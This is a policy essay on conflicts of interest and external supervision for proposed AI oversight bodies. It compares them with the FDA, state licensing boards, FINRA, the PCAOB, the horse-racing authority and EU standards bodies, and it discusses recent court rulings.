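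Conditions attached to shares can matter as much as their value. In 2024 OpenAI was criticised over exit agreements under which former staff could lose shares they had already earned if they disparaged the company, and it dropped the condition. Oversight bodies should ask candidates about such agreements as well as about what they own, because overseeing a company requires being free to criticise it.

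Philanthropic money is harder to classify. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, also funds AI safety research and was among LawZero's first donors. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of such research, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), by the British campaign group The Citizens, criticised the government's choice of Paul Christiano as an adviser partly because he had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it made the grant. The overlap is documented, but the suggestion that it compromised his advice is the campaigners' inference.

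A researcher with a grant from an Anthropic investor doesn't get richer when Anthropic does. The researcher may still avoid conclusions that would annoy the donor, or the donor may choose people who already agree. This could even favour stricter rules than most companies want. The grant should still be declared, and the EU form covers it because the form includes non-profit funders.

Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that some of the FDA's patient and consumer representatives belong to groups that drug companies fund, yet the agency has worried less about them than about its scientists. An AI oversight body would make the same mistake if it checked its engineers for industry ties but not its civil society members.

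Computing credits and early access to models are also worth money. A university laboratory may depend on them to do its research, and a developer can withdraw them without breaking any promise. The EU form's question about support other than money should cover credits, but it would be clearer if it named both credits and early access. Wei and colleagues recommend giving academics computing power and funding that don't come from industry, which would reduce the dependence, whereas disclosure only records it.

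*Expected jobs* are the hardest tie to regulate, since a member may hope for an offer that nobody has made. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were more lenient to other prospective employers. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015), who followed 336 SEC lawyers, found evidence that those who left for private practice had enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skill.

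The difference may be that patent applicants value a lenient examiner, while law firms value a tough opponent. AI companies might value either quality. It seems sensible to make members wait before joining a company whose case they decided, but neither study tested waiting periods or how long they should be.

Conflict-of-interest rules barely address intellectual stakes. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, an article about medical advice, describes researchers who resist evidence against the theory on which they have built their careers. An AI scientist known for one method of testing models might defend it just as hard without any industry funding. Excluding everyone with a firm view would leave few people worth consulting, so it is better to appoint people who disagree with one another.

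### What strict rules cost

In 2007 Congress required the FDA to reduce each year the rate at which it granted conflict-of-interest waivers to advisory committee members. It dropped the limit in 2012, after complaints that the rules made it hard to fill seats with qualified people. Pham-Kanter's results suggest that excluded experts with ties to several competitors might have voted no differently from anyone else.

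The AI panels had less trouble recruiting members. The EU filled all 60 seats despite its ban on current employees, and more than 2,600 people applied for the UN's 40. But even with this many applicants, a rule that also excluded former staff would remove expertise that is hard to replace, because few other applicants will have tested an unreleased frontier model.

ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* takes a much stricter view, arguing that companies have put so much money into universities and think tanks that the Commission cannot manage the resulting conflicts. That seems too pessimistic, because officials can distinguish a small grant five years ago from a salary today. But ICCL also makes a strong practical point that companies could get the Commission's decisions overturned in court if the panel isn't impartial. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice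 ruled for a drug company that had challenged a decision over an expert's ties to a rival product. An AI developer facing a penalty would have a strong reason to look for similar ties on the panel.

An oversight body can use someone's knowledge without giving them a vote. The World Health Organization's cancer agency invites specialists with conflicts of interest to its evaluations, but doesn't let them draft the conclusions or take part in the final judgement. The EU panel can hold hearings with companies, as long as it publishes the participants and its conclusions. The body loses little this way, because an engineer can explain how a test works in an afternoon and leave before the vote.

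Counting employees and investors as industry already keeps them out of the public seats. I would count paid consultants as industry too, and bar every member from voting on their own company. For weaker ties, such as a job that ended years ago or a small grant from an investor's foundation, published declarations and recusal from specific decisions are probably enough. A waiver should name the member and the interest, and explain why an expert without a conflict would not do. An advisory council should also publish its members' interests, even if it calls them representatives.

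## What would effective supervision of an AI oversight body look like?

Recusal and limits on shareholding deal with personal interests that officials know about. A body of practitioners can still sincerely favour its industry, as Tennessee's medical board did. The main remaining check on that bias is an outsider who can overrule the body. American states have had a strong reason to appoint such outsiders since 2015, when the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by practitioners has antitrust immunity only if the state actively supervises it.

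### What the states changed after 2015

Georgia has its governor supervise licensing boards under a 2016 law that lets the governor approve, change or veto the rules they write. A governor answers to voters and can refuse a rule, but has little time to study it. For that reason, the judge in the SmileDirect case wanted evidence that Georgia's governor had done more than sign a form.

In 2015 Oklahoma's governor ordered boards controlled by practitioners to send many of their licensing decisions to the state attorney general for review. That office has lawyers who understand antitrust, but in many states the same office also advises the boards and defends them in court, so its lawyers may end up reviewing decisions they helped make.

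In 2017, Mississippi set up a commission of the governor, the secretary of state and the attorney general to review new board rules. Voters can see who is responsible for a rule, but all three have other full-time jobs.

Other states rely on an umbrella agency, a department that houses many boards. In Connecticut, complaints about any of sixteen health boards go to the commissioner of public health, according to National Law Review. The commissioner has 15 days to decide whether to treat the board's decision as a proposal that the commissioner can change or reject. The commissioner in 2015 was a doctor, so a court might have questioned whether she was independent enough to supervise the medical board.

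An umbrella agency seems the best of the four models because its permanent staff can learn how each board works. Connecticut's version, however, reviews only decisions that someone complains about. Workload is a problem for every model. The 1,790 boards that Allensworth counted come to about 36 per state. If each board sent its state's supervisor ten rules or orders a year, the supervisor would have to decide more than one every working day.

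Slivinski (2025), in *The Case Against State Occupational Licensing Boards*, thinks states have used the vagueness of "active supervision" to avoid reform. Many states review each board every few years, but he describes those reviews as rubber stamps, sometimes with only a quick financial audit. He gives no count of how many rules the reviewers examined, changed or blocked, and he would abolish many licences altogether.

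States could easily publish those numbers, which would help show whether he is right. A low rejection rate would be hard to interpret on its own, because a board that expects a strict reviewer may drop its worst ideas before submitting them.

### How to tell a review from a signature

In October 2015, FTC staff described what they would accept as active supervision. The supervisor must review a restriction before it takes effect, gather the relevant facts, judge the restriction on its merits against the standards the legislature set, and issue a written decision with reasons. That decision is evidence that the review took place, and it makes the state politically responsible for the result.

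The staff's main example is a rule that only dentists may whiten teeth. The supervising agency would do the following:

1. Notify dentists, other whitening providers and the public, and invite comments.
2. Get the board's full record, including who stands to gain or lose.
3. Collect published research on the risks of whitening and on the training it requires.
4. Find out what whitening costs at dentists and elsewhere, and check the figures where appropriate.
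5. Hold a public hearing, unless the board has already held a suitable one.
6. Accept, change or reject the rule, and explain why.

Nobody did any of this before North Carolina's dental board sent its letters.

The staff also list arrangements that don't count as supervision. A health secretary who has one vote among several on the board is not a supervisor, and neither is an official who joins the discussion but can't block a decision. Regular advice from the attorney general isn't enough. An independent agency with staff, money and a legal veto also doesn't qualify if it gives the board's proposals only a cursory look.

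When the board disciplines a practitioner, the supervisor should read the board's evidence, add to it if necessary, and reconsider the case from scratch. The staff also say that a pattern of punishments against several practitioners may substantially affect competition.

These requirements have two limits that matter for AI. They are meant to establish that the state itself chose the restriction, and the staff quote an earlier Supreme Court ruling that the question is "not how well state regulation works". A state could therefore pass by carefully adopting a bad rule. The requirements also apply only to decisions that restrict competition, so they would not catch a safety standard that is too weak. An AI supervisor would need to follow the same procedure but ask the broader question of whether the rule protects the public well enough.

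### Three federal supervisors

Congress has let private corporations regulate brokers, auditors and horse racing, each under a federal agency.

| | FINRA (brokers) | PCAOB (auditors) | HISA (horse racing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves new rules | SEC, for most rules | SEC, for most rules | FTC |
| Who can rewrite them | SEC | SEC | FTC, since December 2022 |
| Who hears appeals | FINRA's appeals council, then the SEC, then a federal appeals court | The PCAOB's own board, then the SEC, then a federal appeals court | An FTC judge, then the FTC, then a federal court |
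| Who controls the money | FINRA, mainly from members' fees | The SEC approves the budget; listed companies and brokers pay | The FTC approves the budget; the racing industry pays |

The SEC supervises FINRA's *rules* fairly closely. Since 1975, most new rules have needed SEC approval before they take effect, and the SEC can add or remove rules itself.

*Quasi-Governmental Prosecution After Jarkesy* (Ryan, 2026) describes how discipline gets much less supervision. FINRA's staff can demand documents and testimony without approval from a court or the SEC, and an individual who ignores the demand is usually barred from the industry for good. A FINRA employee and two volunteers from the industry decide any case that goes to a hearing. The loser can appeal to a council of volunteers from inside and outside the industry, and then to the SEC, which considers the penalty afresh.

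FINRA punishes at least several hundred firms and people in a typical year, but only about two dozen of those penalties follow a contested hearing, and no more than a handful reach the SEC. Most of the rest end in settlements or defaults. Ryan, a former FINRA enforcement official, is not a neutral source, since he now works for the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which sues federal agencies. Settlements are subject to some indirect supervision because both sides know that an appeal is possible, but the SEC normally has no part in FINRA's decisions about whom to pursue and what to offer them.

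In the worst failure, both the private body and its supervisor missed a huge fraud. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market, ran it until 2008 while FINRA, its predecessor and the SEC all examined his brokerage. In 2009 the SEC's inspector general reported that the agency had received detailed complaints about Madoff for years but had sent inexperienced staff, who never checked with an independent party that his trades had taken place.

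The SEC has much more control over the PCAOB. It appoints all five board members, after consulting the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair, and since a 2010 Supreme Court ruling it has been able to remove them for any reason. It also approves the budget, which was $400 million for 2025. The money comes from listed companies and brokers, so audit firms can't weaken their regulator by withholding it.

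Even so, the SEC rarely reviews the PCAOB's disciplinary cases. Ryan counts nine appeals to the SEC in the board's first two decades, about 2 per cent of its cases. Only two went on to a federal court, and one of those took more than nine years before the accountant won. The law also keeps proceedings secret until the PCAOB imposes a final penalty, so the public never learns about cases that end without one.

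The SEC's control over the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) didn't protect the board's staff from industry influence. Between 2015 and 2017, current and former PCAOB employees, some of whom KPMG had hired, gave the audit firm confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over the lists and over cheating on internal exams.

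In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and move its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision. That July the PCAOB's chair left at the request of the SEC's new chairman.

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA) proposes rules on doping and racetrack safety, and the FTC must approve any that are consistent with the law. In 2022, for example, the FTC told HISA to modify parts of its enforcement rules.

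The authority punishes violations through another private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Welfare Unit, which tests the horses. A trainer can accept a doping charge or take it to arbitration. An FTC judge can then consider the case from scratch, and so can the FTC itself. The suspension or fine stays in force during these reviews unless the judge or the FTC pauses it.

The authority has also fought with the industry about money. It first based its fees partly on prize money, and billed Churchill Downs, the company that runs the Kentucky Derby, about $2 million. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled that the formula was "arbitrary and capricious", according to *Off to the Races* (2026), by the law firm FBT Gibbons. The authority now charges by the number of starts. Churchill Downs has since asked the FTC to review the authority's governance, transparency and technology controls (Tupikova,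 *Churchill Downs Asks the FTC to Investigate Horse Racing's Own Regulator*, 2026). The company would benefit from lower fees and a weaker regulator, so its request isn't evidence that the authority has done anything wrong.

In all three systems, the appeals come almost entirely from people who think their punishment was too harsh. Nobody appeals because FINRA dropped a case or settled it leniently. That may be tolerable if the main worry is an overzealous regulator, but an AI body could easily be too lenient with its members. Its supervisor should review a sample of the cases it closes and the models it passes, and be able to reopen them. Britain's medical watchdog already has a similar power to appeal against lenient penalties for doctors.

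### How much public power a private body can hold

The US Constitution gives federal power to Congress, the president and the courts, so Congress can't hand it to a private company. Under the *private nondelegation doctrine*, a private body may help an agency only if the agency remains in charge. The Supreme Court applied that idea in 1940, when it upheld a law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

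The Supreme Court returned to the question in June 2025 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which concerned a private corporation that helps the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) run a subsidy programme. The Court upheld the arrangement because the corporation must follow the FCC's rules, the FCC makes the final decisions, and anyone harmed by the corporation's actions can ask the FCC to reconsider them from scratch. Legis1, a website on legislation, reads the ruling as requiring only that a private body's recommendations receive an agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

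If that reading is right, the constitutional test for rules is easier to pass than the antitrust test for licensing boards. An agency that approved everything without reading it could satisfy the Constitution, but a state official who did the same would not count as an active supervisor. Congress shouldn't assume that an AI body is well supervised just because a court has upheld its structure.

HISA has tested the doctrine more than any other body:

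- In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down its power to make rules because the FTC couldn't change them.
- Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, much as the SEC can with FINRA's. The Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits have since accepted the rulemaking arrangement.
- In June 2025 the Supreme Court sent the cases back to the appeals courts to reconsider after its FCC ruling.
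- The Sixth Circuit upheld the whole law again in December 2025.
- On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the authority's enforcement powers, which it had not considered in 2022.

The Fifth Circuit objected that the authority can investigate, search and bring charges on its own, and that the FTC can step in only after the authority has imposed a penalty. The court said the SEC has stronger tools over FINRA, because the SEC can enforce the rules itself, cancel FINRA's registration and remove its directors. The Sixth Circuit thought the FTC had enough control, since it can write rules that limit how the authority investigates.

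The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) defends the law with the example of a rule on how often a jockey may strike a horse. If the authority finds a violation after watching a video of the race, an FTC judge can watch the same video and decide afresh, so the authority's finding is in practice only a recommendation. The example is well chosen, but a search of a trainer's barn is different because a later appeal can't undo it.

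In August 2026, the government and the authority each asked the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's ruling. The Fifth Circuit has put the ruling on hold, so the law remains in effect in most racing states. The dispute matters for AI because an AI oversight body would also have to demand documents and inspect laboratories before any federal official had reviewed the case.

Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* describes similar challenges facing FINRA. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the expulsion. In June 2025 FINRA proposed a rule requiring such a review. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit rejected a challenge from Eric Smith, whom FINRA had barred for life, because he hadn't raised his constitutional arguments with the SEC. The judges added that he might otherwise have had a right to a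 jury trial.

Two FINRA member firms and their chief executive filed a broader suit in Delaware that April. They say a clearing firm, which processes a broker's trades, dropped one of the firms soon after FINRA published its complaint and before any hearing. An AI body whose only power is to publicise a company's failings could do similar damage, so a supervisor ought to see serious accusations before the body publishes them.

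The Constitution also limits how federal officials with significant power can be appointed, and nobody in government appoints FINRA's leaders. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, argues that this makes FINRA a bad model for AI oversight. This objection applies less to the PCAOB because the SEC appoints its board members and can remove them.

Much of the legal risk depends on whether membership is compulsory. A Sixth Circuit judge pointed out in Smith's case that brokers once joined self-regulatory bodies by choice, but since 1983 have had to join one to work. That makes it much harder to argue that they agreed to give up a jury trial. The Cato Institute makes the related point that if federal law required a company to get a private body's certificate before releasing an AI model, a refusal could cost the company billions of dollars.

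A voluntary SAFA raises few constitutional questions but exposes its members to antitrust suits. A compulsory one with an agency in charge would reduce the antitrust risk, but companies could bring the same kinds of challenges that FINRA and HISA have faced. Hassabis's plan would start with voluntary participation and later make it a condition of releasing models in the United States. Before that change, Congress would have to settle who makes appointments, how appeals work and who controls investigations. Otherwise, a court could strike the body down just as companies came to depend on it.

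Kevin Frazier examined the FINRA model in a 2026 paper, *Move Fast and Delegate Things*. In the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, he calls the case for giving substantial authority to private experts serious. He cites government's lack of expertise, its slow procedures, the investment that safety testing needs, and the chance that other countries would trust an independent body more than one run by Washington. But he thinks the argument is incomplete, because audited self-regulation has a history of recurring failures and constitutional barriers that its advocates may not fully acknowledge.

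The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* expects allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American oversight body that industry pays for. The body's independence from Washington won't reassure them much if it depends on OpenAI and Google instead.

### Four bodies compared

The Supreme Court's four requirements apply legally only to American state action, but they are also useful for judging other bodies. The last three rows add tests the Court didn't need.

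| Test | North Carolina's dental board before 2015 | FINRA | EU harmonised standards | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone outside reviews the substance | No | Yes for most rules, seldom for discipline | Yes, the Commission checks each standard against the law | No reviewer reported |
| That reviewer can veto or change decisions | Not the letters, which bypassed the courts and the state's rules commission | Yes | Can refuse a standard or withdraw its legal effect, but can't edit it | No |
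| The reviewer actually decides | No | Yes for most rules; settlements rarely reach the SEC | Yes, before a standard gains legal effect | No |
| The reviewer has no stake in the market | There was no reviewer | Yes | Yes | There is no reviewer |
| Funding the industry can't withhold | No, dentists' fees | Partly, since members must join and pay | Partly; companies pay their experts, and the EU funds some other groups | Not announced; Hassabis proposed industry money |
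| Supervisor has its own experts | No | Yes, though they missed Madoff | Some; officials observe the drafting | No supervisor; CAISI tests some models |
| Public records | Nobody outside seems to have known of the letters | Complaints and decisions online, but exempt from freedom-of-information law | Drafts open to comment, but experts' names and employers secret | None announced |

SAFA does no better than the dental board on the four legal requirements. SAFA's plans could still change, and the dental board had legal authority that SAFA lacks. But developers already have considerable control over who checks them. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) reports that the companies are building their own audit systems and choosing the outside evaluators.

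The EU system does well on review, even though its drafting committee has many industry members and publishes little about them. This is some reason to think a strong reviewer can make up for a poorly balanced committee. For example, the Commission refused ISO/IEC 42001, which companies had reportedly pushed hard for.

How an oversight body is funded matters more when it has few members. FINRA has more than 3,200 member firms, so losing a typical one would have little effect on its budget. If five AI developers shared a body's cost equally, one departure would remove a fifth of its income, and the staff would know that. A levy set by law would solve this, and so would charging a wider group, as the PCAOB does. The Council on Foreign Relations would go further and keep all industry money out of defining "safe" and "tested". Companies could instead pay for shared testing tools through a technical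 body such as MLCommons.

### Would the supervisor approve everything?

A supervisor that can't judge the work will probably approve it. A state official with 36 boards to watch mostly has to trust them, and Madoff deceived even a specialised agency with its own examiners. Supervising an AI oversight body is harder than either of those tasks. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a certificate soon goes out of date if the developer keeps changing the model. Companies also decide, for each release, whether to give evaluators access, and they require confidentiality agreements.

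But an AI supervisor would have far fewer decisions to review. If ten developers each released four major models a year, it would have 40 releases to review, fewer than one a week. It could examine every decision that matters, whereas the SEC reviews only a handful of FINRA's cases. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* supports a FINRA for AI but argues that having only a few labs as members raises the risk of capture, so the members shouldn't decide which companies the rules cover, and federal review has to be real.

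The supervisor also doesn't need to know as much as the developers, as long as it can repeat the oversight body's tests. An official who has never ridden a horse can watch a video and count how many times a jockey used the whip. An AI oversight body could make its tests similarly easy to check by keeping the exact version of each model it tested, along with the prompts and results, and giving the supervisor's staff access to them. The staff could then rerun a few tests from each evaluation without warning. This wouldn't work for every judgement, such as whether a laboratory has a careless culture, but it would make careless or dishonest testing much riskier for the testers.

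Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire people able to do this work. CAISI, the American equivalent, would be the obvious place to start, though SAFA's planners doubted that it had the resources. Legislators should respond by funding it, because a supervisor that borrowed staff from the companies or SAFA would be using their own people to check their work.

Secrecy is a harder problem than expertise. A report on how a model helps someone make a biological weapon can't be published, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects a body with early access to every lab's models to become a major target for spies. The body could still publish which models it tested, how many failed, what it required the developer to change, and how often the supervisor disagreed with it. Cleared officials and a committee of Congress could see the rest.

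### Would politicians capture the supervisor?

The other objection is that a government supervisor may serve the president. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, and Gadinis writes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. That includes the SEC and the FTC, which together supervise the three private regulators described above. A president could press a supervisor to go easy on a favoured developer or to hold back a rival's model. The PCAOB's leaders changed after each of the last two changes of president before 2025, so this isn't a remote possibility.

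Gadinis prefers the model used to set international accounting standards. The International Accounting Standards Committee began in 1973 as a group of professional bodies. The SEC would not recognise its rules unless it changed, and in 2001 a new board replaced it. Members now worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew their salaries from a foundation they didn't control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over who sits on the body but no power over the rules themselves. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

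This model would protect an AI standards body from any one government, and it is much better than having three companies write the rules. But it wouldn't count as supervision under the four requirements, since nobody outside the body could reject a particular standard. Accounting can manage without such a check partly because each country decides whether to adopt the rules. The accounting board isn't fully independent either. In October 2008, under pressure from European governments, it relaxed its rules on how banks value some assets and skipped its usual consultation.

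It may be better to combine the two approaches. An independent board, whose members have no ties to developers, would propose the standards, and a federal agency would have to approve them before they became binding. The agency would publish each proposal along with its reasons for accepting, changing or rejecting it. A president who wanted a weaker rule could still get one, but the public could see what the board had recommended. Companies and members of the public should be able to challenge the decision in court. Judges can't choose the right level of safety, but they can throw out a decision that has no good reason behind it, as the horse-racing authority found with its fees.
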